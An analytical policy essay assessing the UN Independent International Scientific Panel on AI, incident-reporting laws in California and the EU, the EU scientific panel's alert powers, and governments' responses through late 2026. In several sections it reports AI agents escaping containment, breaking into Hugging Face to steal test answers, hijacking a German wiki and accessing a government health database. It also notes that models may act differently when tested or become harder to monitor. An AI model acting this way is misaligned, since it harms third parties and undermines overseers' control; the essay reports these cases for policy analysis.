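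*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's page introducing the brief, promises options for remedies but no recommendations. The options come from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, where organisations report accidents, admit outside inspectors and use several layers of protection. The Panel notes that no single company or country sees enough AI incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, which is a reason to share incident reports.

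The distinction between options and advice was lost at the brief's launch. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member, said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's own news service then reported the brief as a call for action, in an article that Global Issues republished as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

### The price of publishing early

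The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's term for a text that is still being edited. It promised to post updates at the same address and list the earlier versions there. Regular updates suit a subject on which new facts keep emerging. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing a week before the brief came out, describe further misconduct by OpenAI's agents revealed in the previous two weeks, including an attack on another software service.

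The disadvantage is that mistakes reach governments before anyone corrects them, and an official who quotes the September text may later find that the Panel has changed it. One harmless mistake is in the press release, where Lu's short statement contains the same sentence twice. Errors of substance are harder to spot, and the timetable gave outsiders little time to look for them. The IPCC gave experts eight weeks to comment on the first draft of its 2021 volume, twice as long as the Panel had between OpenAI's technical report and publication.

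Two weeks after the launch, two earlier critics of the Panel and a colleague published *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They note that the Panel describes words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand that does not imply a humanlike mind. But elsewhere in the brief, the Panel writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of their group. An outside reviewer would probably have questioned that sentence.

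Tucker and colleagues object mainly to the Panel's diagnosis, which they think treats a company's failure as a technical puzzle about the model. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because it gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its limits weakly. They would rather hold companies liable for the damage, which does not require anyone to accept a disputed theory about catastrophe.

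The Panel had anticipated part of this. It wrote that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices", and it discussed liability, including the difficulty of proving what caused the harm, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. Explaining the agents' behaviour is also compatible with blaming the company. A court deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care would ask whether the company could have foreseen what its agents did, and would need the kind of research the Panel reviewed to answer that. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise look for a middle ground between those who see a security failure and those who see a training failure.

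### A slower subject for the second brief

The second brief, on how countries can build their AI capacity, appeared in late November, just before an AI safety summit in Barbados. So the Panel timed both briefs for meetings of governments, and the diplomatic calendar seems to influence its schedule as much as the technology does.

According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel found that countries can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. It advised starting from the problem to be solved, and described data as the most reusable and currently least funded investment. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, adds that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get past its safety protections more easily in some of them. The Panel suggests writing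 test questions with native speakers, which would let a country check a system for itself.

These findings should remain useful for years, but the Panel's claim, as reported by Xinhua, that countries taking these routes can "sidestep many AI risks" needs more caution. The Panel had warned in July that anyone who adapts an open model may weaken or remove its safeguards, and that the model's developer cannot monitor how people use it. A country that adapts such a model depends less on a foreign company but takes over much of the work of keeping the model safe.

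### Does the Panel duplicate the International AI Safety Report?

RealKM's *AI resources update* (2026) traces the mandate of the International AI Safety Report to the world leaders at the 2023 summit. The report was already in its second edition when the Panel first met. A yearly report proved too slow, so two shorter updates came out between the first and second editions.

| | International AI Safety Report | The Panel |
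|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 summit | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Experts | Over 100 contributors | 40 members |
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec institute that Bengio founded | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with members from UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency |
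| Main reports | January 2025 and February 2026 | July 2026; next due May 2027 |
| Shorter papers | October and November 2025 | September and November 2026 |

In its preliminary report, the Panel calls other assessments valuable but "limited by geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity". Lack of continuity does not describe the International AI Safety Report, which has been published for longer and more often than the Panel's own work. The Panel's claim to breadth is stronger, because the General Assembly appointed its members and its work covers agriculture, schools and culture as well as the dangers of advanced models.

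The two overlap most on those dangers. The brief on OpenAI's agents would have fitted easily into the International AI Safety Report, but the one on national capacity would not. Some repetition is useful, because a government that distrusts a British-run report may accept the same finding from a UN body. If both keep to their current schedules, governments will also get a new assessment of advanced AI every few months.

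The two reports are not independent, however. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and Bernhard Schölkopf, a German computer scientist on the Panel, also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. Sharing people makes it easier to avoid wasted work. But a minister who finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two confirmations, especially where the Panel cites the other report as its source.

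### Evidence that developers hold

The Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, so however quickly it writes, it depends on what others have published. Developers hold much of the evidence it needs most. The Panel noted in July that even government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share.

The Hugging Face incident became public partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Both companies disclosed it, and METR investigated. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders would probably have had to wait for OpenAI to tell them. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that even this case probably fell outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, which exempts tests carried out before a product reaches the market. The most capable models are often still at that stage.

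Published company figures can also mislead. The Panel says that AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but its source is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and the figure covers only Google. At the report's launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose UN office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, said that the report's findings on unequal access to AI were "independently verified". The members had reviewed other people's evidence, which is useful but falls short of verifying it.

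Unpublished material can change how reviewers judge an AI company's safety measures. In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the Panel had worked only from the public version, it would have had reason to rate that monitoring more highly.

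METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards. The main reason stops applying as models improve. METR's review covered the situation in July and was published in October, and Anthropic announced its next models in November. Privileged access gave METR a better view of the evidence but did not make its conclusion hold for longer.

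The Panel could ask companies for similar access, although its mandate does not oblige them to agree. If they agreed, the Panel could not show governments the confidential evidence behind its findings, and critics already complain that it asks for too much trust.

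## What can governments do before the evidence is clear?

Governments can pass laws requiring AI developers to disclose unpublished evidence, which the Panel can only request. Such laws are evidence-seeking policies, meaning their main purpose is to produce information. People who disagree about AI regulation often support these policies, but they disagree much more about how much proof governments need before restricting what developers may do.

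### How much proof should a rule need?

Few people object to basing policy on evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that members of the public and organisations submit to US regulators, cites a 2021 memorandum in which the Biden administration promised that federal agencies would base their decisions on the best available science and data. Basing decisions on evidence becomes difficult when the best available evidence is weak.

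Casper and colleagues argue that if governments demand too much proof before regulating, they will systematically neglect certain risks. Such governments will act on harms that are easy to count, but not on those that have never happened before or that only the company that built the model can see. Casper and colleagues therefore want regulation to begin by helping people identify, study and debate the risks. They set out 15 goals for doing so and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do considerably more.

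The tobacco and fossil fuel debates are a good reason to check who is asking for more proof, but not every such request is a delaying tactic.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors take a similar position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They want policy to draw on scientific understanding and to help produce evidence faster. For example, governments could encourage tests before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for faults in models. Bommasani and colleagues also warn against treating a lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing.

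### The case against early rules

Arvind Narayanan, one of those co-authors, is also a leading critic of early restrictions. He and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection is that an early rule can write a mistaken view of the technology into law. Regulators have to sort products into categories, and businesses then organise themselves around those categories. They give the example of classing all AI in insurance or hiring as "high-risk". Some of those systems make decisions about people's lives, while others only turn scanned pages into text. The EU AI Act partly avoids this problem by exempting systems that perform a narrow procedural task, but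 its drafters could not make exceptions for tasks nobody had thought of yet.

Early rules can also favour large companies. Compliance costs of €200,000 a year would be 20% of revenue for a firm that earns €1 million but 0.002% for one that earns €10 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but a small firm may still build a dangerous model. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about licences and other measures meant to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. When many products depend on the same model, one flaw affects them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

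A mistaken law may be hard to undo, because repealing it takes a new majority. Lawmakers can change course, as the EU did when it postponed its duties for high-risk systems, but that required an amending law.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the use of probabilities to justify restrictions. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to any calculation of whether to act or wait. However, a government that waits is also judging the danger, even if it never estimates a probability.

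Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing now to limit the damage from events that nobody can predict. They divide the measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building up expertise in government, research on risks and international cooperation
- early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against known dangers
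- more competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three would help however AI develops. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but still recommend pursuing it cautiously. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience matters for gradual, widespread harms as well as catastrophes.

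Resilience works best when a society can recover from the first shock and learn from it. It is less convincing for irreversible harms, which most worry supporters of early restrictions. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how likely such harms are. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that a leading AI research conference should help experts agree, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider agreement unlikely because the disagreement comes from different worldviews, which new data may not change.

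Governments can require incident reports before experts agree. Casper and colleagues call for "evidence-seeking policies", as do Narayanan and Kapoor, and California and the EU already have such policies.

### Rules that produce evidence

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. The largest of them must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, review it every year and post important changes within 30 days. According to the National Law Review, developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's text, published by the law firm Sidley, requires large developers to send that office summaries of their risk assessments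 for models they use internally.

The office has set up a channel for these confidential reports (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The public cannot obtain them through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that they go to the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets removed, and that the office will start publishing summaries of incidents in 2027. After 11 months, outsiders therefore have no official count of reported incidents. The Panel cannot assess the confidential reports, so it would benefit from the law only through those summaries.

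The law may also miss incidents that governments would want to know about. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the incident happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

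Arnold and Llerena think the break-in may meet some of these conditions but doubt it meets all of them. In July, it was unclear whether the agents intended to deceive anyone, and stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties. A company may also need to investigate fully before it knows whether it must report, even though reporting is meant to prompt an investigation. New York and Illinois use the same definition in their own laws. Even when a company must report, it has to provide little more than a date and a short summary.

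California learned more by investigating OpenAI directly. In November 2026 it sued the company under state unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. If the figure is right, the public had heard about only a small share of these incidents.

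The EU AI Act has a broader reporting duty. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that the Commission's draft guidance on that duty does not cover the Article 55 duty.

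Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in fell under Article 55. Küsters thought it probably did not. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it did, but that future incidents may not. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in anyway. The Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems.

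A company can report only the incidents it knows about. In September 2026 OpenAI filed an EU report about agents that had taken over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, had discovered the takeover. Reporting duties therefore work better alongside independent testing and monitoring. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises an AI Office workshop on what qualifications and independence outside testers should have.

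### Commitments made in advance

A government can also decide now what it will do if a particular sign appears later. This lets it respond faster, because lawmakers debate the response before the emergency. The ozone treaty worked partly this way, since its 50% cut would take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it.

The EU AI Act includes a commitment of this kind. If a developer uses more than 10^25 computing operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission can now demand access to the models but had only 36 people to evaluate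 them.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can count it before a model is finished, but it only roughly indicates what the model can do. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a model just below the EU threshold could do what once required nine times as much computing power. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are equivalent, but that requires a decision, which an automatic rule is meant to avoid.

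Tests measure danger more directly, but they produce false alarms. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 dangerous and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. If an alarm only leads to a closer look, catching 45 of the 50 dangerous models is worth the extra checks. But if each alarm stops a release, most of the delays will be unnecessary. A dangerous model could also look harmless if it recognises that it is being tested.

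Actual harm is the most convincing sign of danger, but it comes last. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a government would probably learn of harm on that scale without a reporting law. Arnold and Llerena sensibly suggest broad triggers for light reporting duties and narrow triggers for heavier ones. The same principle could apply to restrictions, so that a suspicious test result leads to an outside inspection but only a confirmed danger delays a release.

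California largely lets AI companies choose which warning signs to act on. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities, and the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A cautious company may therefore hold itself to stricter rules than a careless one.

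### Rules that expire or can change

A government that is unsure whether a rule will work can give it an end date. Utah did this with its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. Lawmakers set the act to expire in May 2025, so they had to reconsider it after a year. They then extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty.

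An expiry date helps only if lawmakers learn something before it arrives. Otherwise they will have the same argument again with no better evidence, and companies may put off complying, hoping the law lapses. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging every AI policy partly by how much evidence it would produce. Lawmakers could decide at the start what data to collect and what result would justify renewing a temporary rule. They would also need to avoid an end date that removes a safeguard just as the danger grows.

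Governments can also keep a rule and update its details. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to which companies SB 53 covers as the technology develops, but legislators must pass them. Letting a regulator make such changes itself would be faster. Arnold and Llerena favour a narrow power of this kind for incident reporting, because an event that is surprising this year may be well understood by next year.

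### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has its own scientific panel, whose warnings can require a regulator to make a decision. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June. They advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models.

The strongest power of the EU's scientific panel is the "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. A majority of all members, at least 31 if the panel is full, must approve the alert, which has to name the developer and set out the facts and reasons.

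The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the next steps. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. It can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model, and request measures up to and including withdrawing the model from the market. Before acting, the office must inform the AI Board, which represents member states. If it acts, the panel supplies a rapporteur and two other experts to advise on the measures.

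The AI Office has to respond to an alert, but it does not have to agree with it. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first. The regulation does not require the office to explain why it has closed an alert, although the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information from a developer. Only a third of the members need to support such a request. If the office grants the request, only the rapporteur and contributors may see what the developer provides.

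Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to start using the panel's alerts in August 2025, a year before it gained its full investigative powers. But applications for the panel stayed open until mid-September, and the Commission took almost nine more months to appoint the members, so there was nobody to send an alert for ten of those 12 months.

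The panel does not appear to have issued an alert since then either. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work but mentions no alert. The members have still taken part in enforcement by contributing questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after a special meeting on 9 October. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

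An alert would probably have added little in this case, because the companies had disclosed the incidents and the regulator was already investigating. The power would matter more if the experts noticed a danger that the AI Office had missed or did not want to pursue. The office's ability to act would also depend on the law, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

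The EU panel differs from the UN Panel in its independence rules as well as its powers:

| | EU scientific panel | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60, appointed by the European Commission | 40, appointed by the General Assembly |
| Work for AI developers | Barred if it could affect independence | Allowed; members disclose interests to the UN |
| Declarations of interest | Published | None in the preliminary report |
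| Pay | For tasks the AI Office requests | None |
| Company information | Can ask the AI Office to demand it | Depends on what others publish or share |
| Formal warning | Alert about a particular model | None |
| Who must respond | The AI Office, within two weeks | Nobody |

The UN Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in 62 days after OpenAI's announcement, while the EU panel held its special meeting after 80 days. Governments could ignore the UN brief, but two companies had to answer questions that the EU panel helped write. The public may never see those answers.

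### Should the UN Panel be able to issue alerts?

An EU alert has force because the AI Office can investigate and fine companies that sell models in the EU. The UN has no such regulator. If its Panel sent the General Assembly an alert about an American model, only the United States could readily make the developer change it, and the American government opposes the Panel's existence. A warning may achieve little on its own. When the World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020, South Korea and Britain responded very differently to the same warning.

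The power to issue alerts would also make the Panel more political. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* borrows a distinction from science policy between honest brokers, who use evidence to widen the range of choices, and issue advocates, who use it to narrow the choices to the policy they support. An alert could comply with the Panel's rule against prescribing policy because it makes no recommendation, but it would single out one company's model for action, usually an American or Chinese one. Governments would have more reason to fight over who sits on the Panel, and the four members who work for large US technology companies would face suspicion however they voted. The EU reduced that problem by barring such ties and publishing members' declarations of interests, and the UN would have to do the same before giving the Panel this power.

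There is also a good argument for requiring governments to reply to findings. A government that has to reply cannot quietly ignore a finding, and journalists, legislators and courts can hold it to what it says. Governments might promise only to state in writing, within two months, whether they accept a warning and what they plan to do about it.

A formal UN alert would probably bring the Panel more political trouble than influence, because no one could enforce it. A voluntary arrangement looks more promising, and some governments might be willing to join one. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. If either body is created, its members could agree to respond to the Panel's warnings, while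 the Panel limited itself to describing the evidence. Each government would also have to state what it had been planning to do before it received a warning, to show whether the warning had changed anything.

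## What have governments done since the Panel reported?

In the five months since the Panel's preliminary report appeared, no government is known to have changed a law or policy because of it. Governments have praised the report and quoted from it, mostly to support positions they already held. The main decisions on AI since then came from the United States, China, the European Union and California, and nearly all of those decisions have more likely causes than the report.

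### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue opened on 6 July 2026, five days after the report came out, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Counts of total attendance range from 2,200 in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to over 4,200 in EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), and the official summary gives more than 3,000. The higher figures may include people who only registered or who came for other events that week. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, call the Dialogue the first AI forum in which all 193 member states took part, but the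 official count of 163 countries implies that at least 30 did not attend.

The Panel had one hour to present its findings. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the presentation came straight after the opening ceremony, before the ministers' session. The United Nations had said that over 30 of the 40 members would be in Geneva, so delegates could also question them outside the hall.

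*Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an account by the German political foundation FES, describes the Panel's report as the evidence base for the discussions. According to this account, one takeaway from the Panel's work was that AI had so far caused more human rights violations than benefits. There is no common unit for counting violations and benefits, so the finding is more useful as a warning than as a measurement.

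Guterres again went further than the Panel. At the launch he had said "We can no longer say we did not know", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. In Geneva he set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD, 2026). The Panel could hardly have proposed red lines, which are limits that AI developers and users must not cross, because it may not prescribe policy.

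The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions between January and the Geneva meeting. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The Panel may have moved the UN's agenda somewhat towards safety, though the Dialogue had a session on safe AI in its programme anyway. At a private meeting on 23 July that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants said the Panel's report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the talks in Geneva abstract.

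### The co-chairs' summary

The Dialogue's co-chairs published their summary on 8 September, two months after the Geneva meeting. The summary is 18 pages long, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Neither the summary nor any other outcome of the Geneva meeting is binding. The General Assembly had never given the Dialogue the power to make binding decisions, so the lack of them is not evidence against the Panel.

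UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI can help countries develop, provided they build the capacity to use it and weigh its risks
- gaps in infrastructure, data and skills still determine which countries benefit
- governments must protect human rights, and especially children, throughout the life of an AI system
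- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

Few governments would dispute any of this, and they could have agreed on it without a scientific panel. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which are most of what governments would negotiate.

Agreement on human rights looks weaker in governments' own statements. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, finds no reference to human rights in the statements of the Group of 77, Türkiye or Japan, though the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. Uruguay also read out the Group of 77's statement, so the same delegation left human rights out when it spoke for the bloc. The scholars think universal access to AI is the only shared theme likely to produce commitments.

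### The same positions before and after

The United States rejected global governance of AI a week before the Panel reported. At a summit in Washington on 25 June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told governments to treat AI as an opportunity and pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). At the Dialogue, a White House science adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump said again in September that the United States "rejects" global governance of AI.

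The American objection does not seem to depend on which part of the UN is involved. In February the US delegate urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Peace and security is the Security Council's job, but when the Council discussed advanced AI on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios still warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the remark.

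China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said at the Dialogue that countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

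China is also setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier proposed it in July 2025, a month before the General Assembly created the Panel. Eleven days after the Dialogue opened, President Xi Jinping gave the keynote at a conference on AI and its governance in Shanghai (Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026)). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement there to establish the organisation. Participants at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined.

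The EU has endorsed the Panel most clearly. In Geneva, its delegation called for a "credible, independent scientific baseline" and warned of a race to the bottom. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) describes the Panel's work as a foundation for future discussions on governance. The EU already had its own AI law and scientific panel, so it was asking other governments to accept a method it already uses.

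The Group of 77 made the most specific use of the report. It told the Dialogue that the Panel had confirmed "through scientific evidence" many concerns that developing countries had raised all along. It cited the findings that a few countries hold most of the computing power, data and expertise, and that AI may widen inequality unless poorer countries get investment. It asked for permanent capacity-building programmes and funding for them.

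The Group of 77 says little in the report changed its mind. It wanted capacity-building before the Panel existed, and its statement doesn't mention the Panel's warning that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. The report may still help the bloc in negotiations, because richer countries can dismiss an opponent's complaint more easily than a finding by 40 scientists, particularly when Germany, Japan and Spain helped pay for the work.

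### Decisions from June to December

None of the main decisions since June clearly passes all three tests of the Panel's influence in this table.

| Decision | Panel cited? | Does the timing fit? | Likely without the Panel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on early access to models, 2 June | Panel had published nothing | No | Yes |
| US suspension of two Anthropic models, June | Panel had published nothing | No | Yes |
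| Agreement on China's new AI organisation, July | None known | No, proposed in 2025 | Yes |
| EU postponement of high-risk duties, in force 27 July | None known | No, proposed in 2025 | Yes |
| US–China deal on AI incidents, by early October | None known | Possibly | Probably |
| White House Accord, 29 September | None known | Yes, eight days after the first brief | Probably |
| EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, after 9 October | None known | Yes | Very probably |
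| California's suit against OpenAI, 16 November | None known | Yes | Very probably |

No national law or parliamentary paper is known to cite the Panel either. A few may well do so, since a reference in a small country's AI strategy could easily go unnoticed abroad. The speeches in Geneva are the only clear official citations found so far, and a speech commits a government to much less than a law does.

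The US government took both voluntary and compulsory measures on AI in June. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and the suspension lasted 18 days.

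Tucker and colleagues, in their July criticism of the Panel, call this kind of intervention "reckless" and point out that officials imposed and lifted the suspension without any process set out in law. They worry that the Panel encourages such behaviour by portraying existing regulation as unfit for advanced models. The suspension is not evidence of that, because the order came before the report. But other governments learned from it that one American department could cut off their access to a model overnight, which is directly relevant to what the Panel says about dependence.

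Less than four weeks after the Panel reported, the EU's amendment took effect, postponing the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, before the Panel had any members, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late. By July, it was probably too late for the Panel's warning that governance lags behind AI's capabilities to stop the delay.

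### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the decision most easily mistaken for a result of the Panel's work. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the Accord as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due a month later.

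The Panel published its brief on the agents that broke into Hugging Face eight days before the Accord was signed, and listed outside inspection among the possible remedies. The Accord deals with the same subject, but eight days is very little time to agree terms with six companies, and the American government had spent the summer rejecting UN involvement. The White House and the companies had also known about the break-in since July, and it gave them a reason to act. The brief could have affected the final wording, but nothing known about the Accord suggests that it did.

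In its October commentary, the Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. It is also hard to tell whether the Panel influenced this deal. The Panel had written that no single country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, but the two rival governments could have reached that conclusion themselves after a summer of incidents.

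California's complaint concerns one company's conduct and relies on state law, so prosecutors would have had the same grounds even if the Panel had never met.

### A co-chair at the Security Council

The Security Council meeting of 23 September was the most prominent official event to involve the Panel after Geneva. France called the meeting while it held the Council's presidency, and it was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio and executives from three leading AI companies spoke (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).

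According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He made these recommendations twelve weeks after telling reporters that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. He is free to advise governments in his own name, but few listeners will separate his personal views from his role as co-chair, and a government that dislikes his advice now has an excuse to call the Panel partisan.

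The other speakers asked for similar things. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards and fast, accurate incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed agreements narrow enough for every country to support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to check one another's systems. If governments create an international reporting system, nobody will be able to tell how much the Panel contributed to that decision.

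On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that session's General Debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. The Panel may have contributed to this attention, but chatbots, job losses and break-ins would have produced most of it anyway.

### Too early to judge?

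The lack of new laws in the five months since the Panel reported is almost no evidence of whether it influences governments, because five months is a short time to change a law. Officials have to read the report, consult other ministries, draft a text and find time in parliament. Britain had arranged in advance to reconsider its climate target when the IPCC reported in October 2018, and it still did not change the target until June 2019.

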